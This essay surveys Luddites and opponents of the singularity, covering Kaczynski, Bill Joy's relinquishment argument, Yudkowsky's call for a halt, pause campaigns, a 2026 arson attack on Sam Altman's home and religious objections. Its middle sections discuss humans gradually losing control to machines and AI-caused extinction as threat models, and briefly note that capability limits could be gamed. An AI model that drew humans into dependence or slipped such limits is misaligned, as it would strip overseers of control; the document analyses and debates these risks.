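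Joshua Glenn's *Beardless in Barnesville* (1996) reports on the congress, which met in a Quaker meeting house in Ohio. Glenn found Mennonite farmers, punks, pagan grandmothers and professional agitators there. The audience questioned Sale about which machines he had used to write and publish his books, and Glenn thought fear of hypocrisy was the one thing everybody shared. The attendees' practical proposals were mild. One man suggested phoning a manufacturer to ask about working conditions before buying anything, and another wanted stop signs instead of traffic lights.

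Sale admitted he did not know how many neo-Luddites there were. In a survey of the movement, circulated by Crow's Nest Distribution as *The Neo-Luddites*, he repeated a Russian scholar's estimate that 50 to 100 million people worldwide had rejected the "technocratic" outlook, but said he could not tell whether it was valid. A few dozen writers and activists knowingly accepted the name. He reached larger numbers by counting people who had never used it, including Indian villagers protecting their forests and French farmers protesting against a trade treaty.

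Sale also forecast that by 2020 the world would be close to a combination of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. In 1995 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, bet him 1,000 dollars that it would not. The two men's book editor judged the bet on the last day of 2020. As Kelly (2021) reports in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, the editor decided for Sale on the environment and narrowly on war, and for Kelly on the economy. Kelly won because Sale needed all three. Sale refused to accept the result, according to a *Wired* article that Rad Geek People's Daily quotes, and he did not take up Kelly's offer of double or nothing for 2045.

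None of this was mainly about the singularity. Glendinning listed supercomputers among the technologies "barraging" society but did not discuss machines that think. Sale predicted a collapse, nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil forecast for the same decades. Neo-Luddites would prevent a singularity if they got their way, since it needs computers, but they objected to computers for what computers already did.

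### Kaczynski's argument about machines and decisions

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, came much closer to the idea of a singularity. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he planted or posted. In 1995 he threatened to send another unless a newspaper printed his manuscript. On the advice of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, *The Washington Post* printed *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), signed "FC". His brother recognised the ideas, and the FBI arrested him in April 1996, ten days before the congress in Ohio began.

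Most of Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, is a case for destroying industrial society. It opens with the claims that no reform can stop the system from depriving people of dignity and autonomy, and that the larger the system grows, the worse its breakdown will be. Kaczynski concludes that it had better break down soon. The passage that singularity writers quote comes much later and has its own argument.

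He wrote that if computer scientists built machines that did everything better than people can, either the machines would make their own decisions or people would keep control of them. He expected people to lose control gradually, rather than hand over power on purpose or have machines seize it. They would let machines make more of their decisions because the results were better, while society grew too complex for people to run without them. Eventually people would be unable to switch the machines off because they would depend on them to stay alive.

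Kaczynski thought that if people kept control, a small elite would run the large systems and everybody else's work would be unnecessary. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest, while a humane one might look after them, finding them hobbies and altering their minds until they were content. He compared people in that condition to domestic animals.

Kurzweil reprinted this passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named Kaczynski as its author only afterwards. In one of the book's imagined conversations, a character called Molly is uncomfortable with a confessed murderer as a spokesman. Kurzweil replies that he is glad Kaczynski is in prison and that his tactics deserve condemnation. Kurzweil took the dangers seriously but thought the remedy unworkable, because there are too many people and too little wild nature left for anyone to go back.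 Bill Joy, who proposed giving up certain lines of research, showed the passage to friends and watched their reactions when they learned who wrote it. He felt he could have been Kaczynski's next target. He also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite "does not dismiss his argument". The publisher of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* later used that remark to promote the book, while saying that it did not justify the crimes.

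A writer on Slashdot returned to the passage in 2001, complaining that no national politician had meaningfully addressed these questions while a murderer had. A computer-science course at the University of California, Davis, includes a copy of Kaczynski's text in its materials, with typing errors corrected in 2019.

People who detest Kaczynski are drawn to the passage because they can separate it from the rest of his argument. The drift it describes requires only a long series of sensible choices, with no malicious machine or sudden intelligence explosion, and a reader can find it plausible without hating industry. Someone who accepts it could just as well conclude that people should keep certain decisions for themselves, or keep the skill to take them back, instead of starting a revolution. Kaczynski's case for destroying the system also depends on his earlier claim that reform is impossible,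 which the passage on machines does not support.

Smith, in *AI Quotes*, agrees with Kaczynski that people should fear handing their decisions to machines but doubts that machines will ever make better ones in a complex and uncertain world. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people will delegate if they believe the machine does better, and if they are wrong they will get worse decisions as well as lose control.

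### The label as an insult, and the people who claim it

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky put the Luddites below the bottom of his scale of shock levels. He wrote that if everyone from level 1 to level 4 despised any group, it was "the Luddites - people with Shock Level Negative Two". He blamed them for regulations, media panic and sabotage, and doubted that any of it had ever accomplished anything. He claimed that if they had had their way, governments would have suppressed the car to protect jobs in the saddle industry. He added that despising a group is not an argument, and gave separate reasons against suppressing technologies.

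Since most people were at level 0, a person at minus two would find even ordinary machines such as telephones alarming. That description does not fit framework knitters, who worked at machines all day, or Kaczynski, who had thought about superhuman AI in some detail. Yudkowsky's list of offences also included regulation, and because he now calls for governments to halt the development of advanced AI, he would be a Luddite under his own definition of 2000.

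Bloggers at The New Atlantis met the same label when they criticised transhumanism. One of them, answering an advocate, wrote that he and his colleagues were "supposedly Luddites", then cited his computer science degree and his study of AI and computer security in support of his case. He argued that people who could not keep malicious software off a blog should not expect to control minds far more complex than their own. The bloggers disagreed about whether a singularity was likely, but all thought it was a choice, and a bad one. They quoted Joseph Weizenbaum, a pioneer of AI, as saying that a belief in inevitability tranquillises the conscience. Weizenbaum called for a pause in technical progress and said that if this was Luddite, then he was a Luddite.

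"Luddite" is still used as an insult. An advocate's web page of replies to doubters, many of them from Kurzweil, is titled *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. All three labels describe a fault in the critic, though some of the objections on the page are political, such as the prospect that the benefits of AI will go mainly to the rich.

Brian Merchant, an American technology journalist, made the best-known recent case for reclaiming the name in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He argues that the Luddites fought the owners of the machines. He told National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* that factory owners were using technology to erode wages and introduce a kind of work that left people "subservient to bosses". He has since applied the argument to AI in a newsletter with the same title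 as his book, and in 2025 he began publishing accounts by workers, including translators and illustrators, who said they had lost their jobs to AI. John Gorman (1995) had made a similar point in a review of Sale's book for a union newspaper, describing the Luddites as rebels against *a* future, one they had never voted for.

Merchant's reading fits the evidence about wages well, but the blogger segyges attacks a weak spot in it in *against the luddites*. The knitters wanted to keep out workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and the new machines let unskilled men, women and children do work that had belonged to a closed trade. These workers were poor too. Binfield's account supports this, since he lists women among the cheaper workers whom employers put on the machines. The Luddites therefore spoke for one group of workers and not for all of them, though this does not show that the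 employers were generous. Binfield thinks that both sides of the modern quarrel are wrong, and that anyone who uses "Luddite" outside its period displays ignorance of history.

His advice has had little effect. Glendinning marked the two-hundredth anniversary of the rising with an online book whose first chapter is titled "I am a Luddite".

### Who fits the word today

Four groups now attract it, and they want quite different things.

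Only the campaigners against advanced AI aim at the singularity itself. PauseAI, which a Dutch software entrepreneur founded in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can show that the systems are safe and the public has a say in them. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on machines that match people at most tasks. Police have arrested several of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The two groups' marches have been small compared with the attention they get. About sixty people came to PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, its largest until then.

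These campaigners are frightened because they accept the intelligence explosion, or something like it, as a real possibility. They would leave almost all other technology alone. The word "Luddite" fits them only in its loosest sense, because they do not meet Glendinning's definition and have little in common with the knitters, who did not fear that stocking frames would cause human extinction.

Opponents of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, are far more numerous. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted 142 local groups in 24 American states by March 2025, and estimated that projects worth 64 billion dollars had been delayed or cancelled in under a year. Residents complain about electricity prices, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and most of them want a particular project stopped or moved. Their concerns are much more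 immediate than the singularity, but if enough of them succeed, AI companies will have fewer computers to pursue it with.

Sale would have counted them all as Luddites. His survey included campaigns against particular projects, such as dams, a supersonic airliner and a giant particle accelerator, and he noted that these campaigns often won. A group that opposes one project does not have to persuade anyone to give up a worldview, and most of its members presumably don't see themselves as part of a movement against computers.

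Workers who fear replacement are the closest match to the men of 1811. In the 1990s Sale found very little resistance among them. The American dockers' union had accepted shipping containers in return for guaranteed wages, and the workforce fell by 90 per cent. Since then some unions have fought harder. In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers struck for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from forcing writers to use it. In October 2024 some 45,000 dockers on the US east and Gulf coasts struck for three days over pay and automation, and their next contract restricted automated equipment.

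Both unions bargained over who would use the technology and on what terms, and neither asked for it to be abolished. The knitters tried to bargain in the same way in 1811, when strikes were illegal. A writer in the union dispute did not need an opinion about superintelligence. The worry comes closer to the singularity if machines come to do nearly all paid work, which is when Kaczynski expected most people to become superfluous to an elite.

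Parents worried about chatbots fit the word "Luddite" least. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one and died by suicide. Other families have brought similar cases, and in September 2025 several parents testified before a United States Senate committee. These parents mostly act through lawsuits and legislators, so there is no membership to count. They have asked for age checks, warnings to parents, safeguards for children in distress, and for companies to be held liable in court for the harm they do. People make the same demands about dangerous toys and drugs, and the demands would make sense even if AI never improved again.

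### Violence

Anti-AI violence has been rare, but one serious case is before the courts. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, early on 10 April 2026. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. According to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026), he went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour, where security staff say he struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill the people inside.

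The charges include attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. Federal prosecutors have added charges concerning explosives and an unregistered firearm. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* quotes the United States Attorney as treating the case as domestic terrorism. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer told a hearing on 8 July he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

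The motive prosecutors allege concerns the singularity more directly than anything the neo-Luddites wrote. Police say they found a document on the suspect that named AI executives and called for crimes against them. Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown* that one section was about "our impending extinction". Campaigners who want a pause share that fear, and their critics may well use the case against them.

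There is little evidence of a connection. PauseAI said that the man had no role in the group, had joined its online forum about two years earlier, and had posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. The group condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their language and tactics.

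## The argument for giving up dangerous technologies, and the replies

Bill Joy, who wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the programming language Java, made the best-known early case for giving up dangerous research. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", which means deliberately giving up technologies too dangerous to develop.

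Joy dated his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle argue about whether robots could be conscious. He had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. He had also expected computer chips to stop improving by about 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He then calculated that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough to make Kurzweil's forecasts possible.

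### Joy's argument

The essay is long and personal, but its argument has five steps:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ in kind from earlier dangerous technologies, because their products could copy themselves.
2. They require knowledge, and no rare materials or large factories, so a small group or one person could use them to kill on a vast scale.
3. Nobody can build adequate defences in time.
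4. Nations can agree to give up a technology, and have done so before.
5. People should therefore limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy wrote that a bomb goes off once, whereas one tiny robot can become many. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had described artificial "bacteria" that could out-compete real ones and reduce all life to dust within days. Copying is an old source of danger, since smallpox spread that way for centuries. The new element would be a person designing what spreads, so Joy's point about copying applies well to engineered germs but less well to intelligent machines. His main evidence about the machines came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north.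 That comparison is about competition with something more capable, and it applies equally if factories build every robot and none copies itself.

The claim about small groups also fits germs better than AI. Training one of the most advanced AI systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, although anyone who gets hold of the finished system can run it on far fewer. This matters for Joy's conclusion, because if knowledge alone is enough to build a weapon, giving it up is urgent but very hard to enforce. A technology that needs large buildings full of chips is less useful to a lone killer and easier to ban.

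Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. One was to settle other planets, but he asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind. The other was to build a shield, such as the kind of immune system Drexler proposed to protect all life from runaway machines. Joy thought the shield might malfunction and attack living things.

Joy looked to the history of weapons for evidence that nations can give up a dangerous technology. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed, and an arms race followed. But the United States later gave up biological weapons unilaterally, because they were hard to invent and would be easy for others to copy, and a treaty followed in 1972. Joy admitted that the three technologies he feared would be harder to police, since companies were developing them for sale. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from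 legitimate work, which would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report their employers.

The biological weapons treaty supports Joy's argument less than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme into the early 1990s. The United States could tolerate the cheating because it had nuclear weapons and little use for biological ones, whereas every large country now sees significant uses for advanced AI.

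### Kurzweil's narrower limits

The essay reached the Extropians' mailing list under the subject line "Luddites are everywhere!" One member called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff", and More replied that he had not read it yet. Ken Clements, who had read it, expected it to be "a watershed event".

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against people who thought the technologies Joy feared were impossible. But he disagreed about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to give up everything, and Joy wanted to give up whole fields. Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained relinquishment", which would ban particular dangerous designs and let the rest of the field continue.

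One of Kurzweil's examples was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building anything that can reproduce itself in a natural environment. Another was the broadcast architecture, in which a machine would have to fetch its instructions for reproduction from a secure central computer each time, whereas a living cell carries its own. Operators could stop the machine from multiplying by switching the computer off. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and research on defences.

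He gave three reasons against giving up whole fields. It would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. It would be economic suicide for any country that tried it. And it would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

The last reason also weakens the case for Kurzweil's own limits, because a terrorist who would defy a ban on nanotechnology is unlikely to respect a design rule. The advantage of narrow limits is that they leave many lawful researchers free to work on defences. His case therefore depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers, and he offered computer viruses as a test. He estimated that protective software had kept the damage from viruses well below a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing, although people had feared that viruses would destroy the networks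 they spread through.

The comparison leaves out what happens after a failure. People who lose their files can restore them and buy better software, but a defence against something that could kill everyone has to work every time. If it had a one per cent chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. The same calculation applies to a ban, which also has to hold every year. According to Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), Kurzweil called the contest between dangers and defences "a race" to which there was no alternative.

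### Other replies to Joy

Max More thought relinquishment both unworkable and wrong. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised both cures and military power, and that if only the responsible ones did so, they would be disarming themselves. He accused Joy of skewing the argument, as Pascal did when he claimed that belief in God was the best bet because disbelief risked an infinite loss. More held that a terrible possible outcome justifies a precaution only if the precaution is likely to work and its drawbacks are not too great, and he thought relinquishment failed both tests.

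Max More described ageing and death as the "serial extinction of humanity", already happening one person at a time. This helps to explain why transhumanists had so little patience with delay, but the comparison is misleading. When individuals die, their children and projects go on, and extinction ends those too. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because mere survival was not enough. A person may reasonably say that about his own life, but it is much harder to justify as a reason for risking the lives of billions of people who would rather survive.

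In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social scientist Paul Duguid (2000) argued that Joy had left society out of his account. They recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours greatly slowed the industry. Consumers were already doing the same to genetically modified food. They also argued that prophets such as Malthus had helped to prevent the futures they foretold by alarming people into action.

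This correction is useful, but it supports Joy more than it first appears to. The restraint came from people who objected, so it is no reason to stop objecting, and the reply includes thanks to Joy for raising the alarm. Its other reassurance, that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities and linguistic competence of a five-year-old, no longer holds.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, denied that anyone could make the judgments Joy wanted. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society overall. If people cannot settle that after decades of driving, he does not see how they could decide in advance which inventions to give up. This is a good argument against banning things like cars, whose harms appear slowly and can be reduced along the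 way, but it is less persuasive about an invention that might leave no chance to correct a mistake.

### McKibben's argument from meaning

All these replies assume that the trouble with the new technologies is danger, so a safe version would be welcome. Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, thought a safe version would be bad too. His book *Enough* (2003) is mainly about parents altering their children's genes in ways the children would pass on. He imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who finds herself unaccountably happy. She cannot tell whether she is falling in love or feeling the effects of a product that a company inserted into her cells before birth. If her parents also paid for extra intelligence, she cannot be sure that even her doubts are her own.

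McKibben made the same point about achievement. According to the review in Salon (2003), he argued that a runner in the twenty-third mile of a marathon learns what she is capable of, while an engineered runner would learn only what her parents had chosen for her. In the Salon interview *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003), he said that this loss of identity saddened him more than the practical dangers or the threats to democracy. He accepted genetic treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, and the screening of embryos for the worst inherited diseases, but he opposed redesigning embryos.

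The book also covers nanotechnology, intelligent machines and the hope of living forever. In *Keep Us Human*, published in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that "it is in our limitations that we find our meaning", and that an eternal robot might be nifty but would not be human. He replied to people who called all this inevitable that societies had refused technologies before. The novelist Margaret Atwood, who reviewed the book warmly in The New York Review of Books, lists his examples, including the samurai who rejected guns, the Chinese who abandoned advanced sea power, and the Amish, who judge each new device by its effect on their community.

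McKibben called these "the most anti-choice technologies" anyone had thought of, because parents would decide for every later generation. The science writer Ronald Bailey, who reviewed the book in *Enough already*, thought McKibben had this backwards. No child chooses its genes now, and a girl who inherited her cheerfulness could ask the same question about her happiness. McKibben can answer that a trait nobody picked is different from one that somebody picked for her, but his argument then depends heavily on that difference.

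In the review *Me and My Double Helixes*, Talbott, an editor who shared McKibben's dislike of genetic manipulation, feared that McKibben had "unwittingly sided with the manipulators". McKibben had compared a genetically engineered pianist, unsure whether her devotion or her proteins moved her fingers, to a player piano. The comparison works only if genes dictate what a person does, as the more enthusiastic promoters of genetic enhancement believe. It fails if genes merely make some things easier, because the pianist would still have to practise.

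His historical examples show that a society can refuse a technology, but also that refusal may leave it vulnerable. Japan and China later faced fleets from foreign powers that had not made the same choice, and the Amish live in a country that defends them.

The argument from meaning applies only indirectly to a singularity, because a machine that outthinks everyone does not change people's genes. *Please, sir, could I have less?*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, found McKibben less convincing on computers than on genes. But a person may well ask what her own effort is for if machines do everything better, and making the machines safe would not answer that question.

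### The Principle of Nonsuppression

Three months before Joy's essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Singularitarian Principles* that singularity advocates should not try to stop any technology, even one they feared. He called this the Principle of Nonsuppression and gave four arguments for it. He opposed banning or regulating even nanotechnology, although he expected it to cause a war.

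The first is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some transhumanists thought nanotechnology would save the world and AI would destroy it, and others thought the reverse. If each camp tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose ground to less thoughtful organisations. That is a sensible reason for technologists to call a truce, but the truce may be bad for everybody else, because if both camps were right about the dangers, the public would be better off with both technologies stopped.

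He argued next that suppression fails in practice. If the Western democracies slowed nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead, just as a refusal to build the atomic bomb could have handed victory to Hitler. He supported stopping dangerous technologies from spreading to more countries, but called it suicide to stop developing them. His argument is much weaker against a ban that covers every country able to do the work, if inspectors can enforce it.

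The third argument is that technophobia spreads. Yudkowsky compared regulating one technology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory, and warned that a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would grow to cover AI. He added that any simple investigation of the subject would lead legislators to include it. But legislators who did so for that reason would be acting on consistent reasoning more than panic. The blogger Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, has since made the institutional version of the argument against Yudkowsky's own allies, warning that a body with the power to stop AI would go on to stop other things. That is a real risk, though half a century of restrictions on nuclear power and biological weapons did not lead governments to restrict computers.

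Finally, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot trust themselves to decide what to suppress. He said he could not presume to know better than the transhumanists who were developing the dangerous technologies, and that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. Joy drew the opposite conclusion from human fallibility, because years of trying to make software reliable had taught him that engineers overrate their designs. Fallibility is a reason to doubt confident builders as well as confident censors, and to prefer the mistake that people can still correct, which is usually waiting.

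Elsewhere in the same document, Yudkowsky also argued against waiting. He thought somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so people could choose only which came first. He preferred superintelligence because a mind can have a conscience, and "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive". He added that delay would leave living people to die of old age, and mentioned that his four grandparents were all alive.

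### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Yudkowsky now argues for the kind of halt he once compared to shooting out the tyres. In March 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a worldwide stop to the largest training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and, if necessary, to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title.

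His early doubts about whether a superintelligence would be kind have hardened, and he now expects one built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, regardless of who builds it or what they intend. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he thinks better alignment research and corporate ethics would not change this, and he compares his confidence to a physicist's confidence that rocks fall off cliffs.

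His values changed along with the forecast. In 2000 he wrote that creating a superintelligence certain to exterminate humanity might still be a goal everyone could share, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on 13 April 2026, three days after the attack on Sam Altman's house, he wants to save everyone, including Altman.

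The case for racing to build superintelligence depends heavily on the forecast chance that it will turn out well. Suppose that chance is p, the first country to build it gains G if it turns out well, and everyone loses D if it does not. If the country's rival holds back, building is worthwhile only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × D. If D is 99 times G, p has to be above 99 per cent. If the rival will build anyway, the danger exists in either case, so racing to be first is worthwhile whenever p is above zero. If p is zero, nobody gains by racing, whatever the rivals do.

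In 2000 Yudkowsky thought a rogue state would win by cheating, but he now thinks it would die with everyone else. His argument depends heavily on other people sharing his forecast. By the same calculation, leaders who put p at one half and distrust their rivals will still race, so a treaty requires either very pessimistic leaders or inspections that leaders trust.

He and Soares rely on inspections as well as persuasion. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It), they accept that some governments may refuse, and point to the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as precedents for catching those that do. Soares also discussed a joint halt by the United States, China and other countries on the podcast episode *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by their colleague Scher (2025), outlines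 a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI work, ban large training runs and restrict some research. Scher admits that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, the problem Joy expected with his own three technologies.

Nuclear arms control is a fair but limited precedent. Yudkowsky recalls that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from having the bomb. But nuclear treaties slowed the spread of a weapon that several countries already owned and kept. A halt to superintelligence would have to bind those in the lead as well as those behind, and stop them from building something that many of them expect to be enormously useful. It would also have to keep up with advances in software, since better training methods reduce the number of chips a secret project would need.

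Yudkowsky insists that only governments should use force, and that they should do so through law, so that everyone can predict and avoid it. He argues that attacks by individuals would not stop AI and would discredit the people trying to stop it. One commenter on his essay agreed that predictable rules are better than vigilantes but objected that states do not always provide such rules, citing Parliament's war against Charles I.

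### Prohibition, a lawsuit and agreed limits

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. The others were an odd mix that included Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and several religious figures, among them a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

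The first condition puts the burden of proof on the builders, and critics can fairly ask how anyone would reach a consensus about a machine that nobody has been allowed to build. One signatory, in the post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), would accept a slightly weaker condition, in which the risk is far lower than it is now but not zero.

A year later, on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy organisation, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Yudkowsky's old argument about partial bans applies to this case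 more than to any treaty, because an order from a California court would bind five American companies but not their foreign competitors.

Some of the companies' leaders have moved part of the way toward the position Joy took in 2000, and are now closer to it than to More's. The Next Web reported that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

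OpenAI's chief scientist suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better predictors score lower. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks, because that could make a model much more capable without it appearing to approach the limit.

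Like Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, this proposal would let work in the field continue, but it limits how capable a system may be, whereas Kurzweil's limits applied to how it is built. The proposal is also voluntary, so More's earlier objection that the less cautious will refuse to join fully applies.

### Whether the word still fits

Joy described his work on Unix and microprocessors at some length, then wrote "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite". Brown and Duguid agreed. His aims matter more than his career in computing, which does not settle the question because the original Luddites were also skilled with machines. He wanted to stop three technologies because they might kill everyone, while keeping the rest of industrial society and its comforts. Calling him a Luddite for that would mean calling the American government Luddite for giving up germ weapons.

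Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop even fewer technologies than Joy did. McKibben is closer to Glendinning and Sale because he doubts that more power makes lives better, but he would still keep vaccines and most of genetic medicine.

The word "Luddite" best fits the 2025 statement on superintelligence, though nobody seems to have intended the comparison. The signatories asked for proof of safety, as any cautious engineer might, but they also asked that superintelligence wait until the public wants it, so a machine could be perfectly safe and still fail their test. The knitters of Nottingham wanted something similar in 1811, when they demanded a say in how their employers used the knitting frames.

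## Religious objections to the singularity

Several religious figures signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, partly for reasons Joy had also given. But religious critics also make claims about God and the human person that played no part in Joy's dispute with Kurzweil, and proving the machines safe would not answer those claims. Few of these critics mention "the singularity" by name. Most write about AI that surpasses people or about what transhumanists hope for. They raise five objections that are easy to confuse with one another.

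The fullest version of most religious objections to the singularity is in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published with Pope Francis's approval. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, to the same subject. He signed it on 15 May 2026. According to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in the admiring Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, that was 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's letter defending workers against the owners of the new industrial machines.

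### Making a god is idolatry

The Vatican's argument has four steps:

1. Only God deserves worship, and only he can satisfy people's longing for meaning.
2. People make AI, train it on what other people have written, and keep it running by their labour.
3. Some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning, or to treat it as something greater than themselves with which they can share their responsibilities.
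4. Anyone who does so puts a human product in the place of God, which is idolatry.

Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths and cannot speak. AI can speak, or seems to, so the Vatican thinks it may be more seductive than the old idols. The Vatican adds that because AI reflects the people who made it, those who worship it are really worshipping humanity.

The third step does not describe most advocates of the singularity. Someone who hopes that a machine will cure cancer is not worshipping it, any more than a patient worships a surgeon. Good wanted his ultraintelligent machine to be docile, which worshippers do not usually want of a god. Some advocates did invite the charge of worship, though. Yudkowsky called superhuman minds "Powers" and recommended that his colleagues appeal to holiness. The objection applies best to people who would let a machine decide what is worth wanting.

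Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, suspects that AI may be more than an empty idol. He takes seriously the idea that some spiritual power is using its builders to enter the world. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he describes AI as the latest product of a union of money, state power and technology that has been displacing nature and tradition for centuries. Readers who do not believe in spiritual powers have no way to check his suspicion, but it affects how a believer might treat AI. A Christian who thinks AI is only software can use it without worshipping it, which is roughly the Vatican's advice, but if something else is at work in it, keeping away is safer. Kingsnorth recommends a kind of asceticism in which people decide which devices to refuse and keep to that decision.

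### Humans are made in God's image and machines are not

According to Genesis, God created human beings in his image. The Vatican infers that a person's worth comes from God and does not depend on skill or success, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a frail old person all have it in full. On this view, a machine could outdo everyone at everything without gaining a person's worth or lowering anyone else's, because God did not make machines in his image.

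The Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, hold much the same view. Their public-policy arm organised *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), whose signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities but denied that it would ever equal people in worth. In June 2023 delegates to the denomination's annual meeting passed a resolution calling for human dignity to be central to any rules for AI. They asked Baptists to approach AI with hope in God's plan, and not to embrace it uncritically or reject it out of fear.

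Neither church needs to deny Good's forecast, which concerned only how well a machine performs. The Vatican calls this way of thinking about intelligence "functionalist". In a footnote, it allows that a future AI might appear truly intelligent but says the AI would still be functional in nature.

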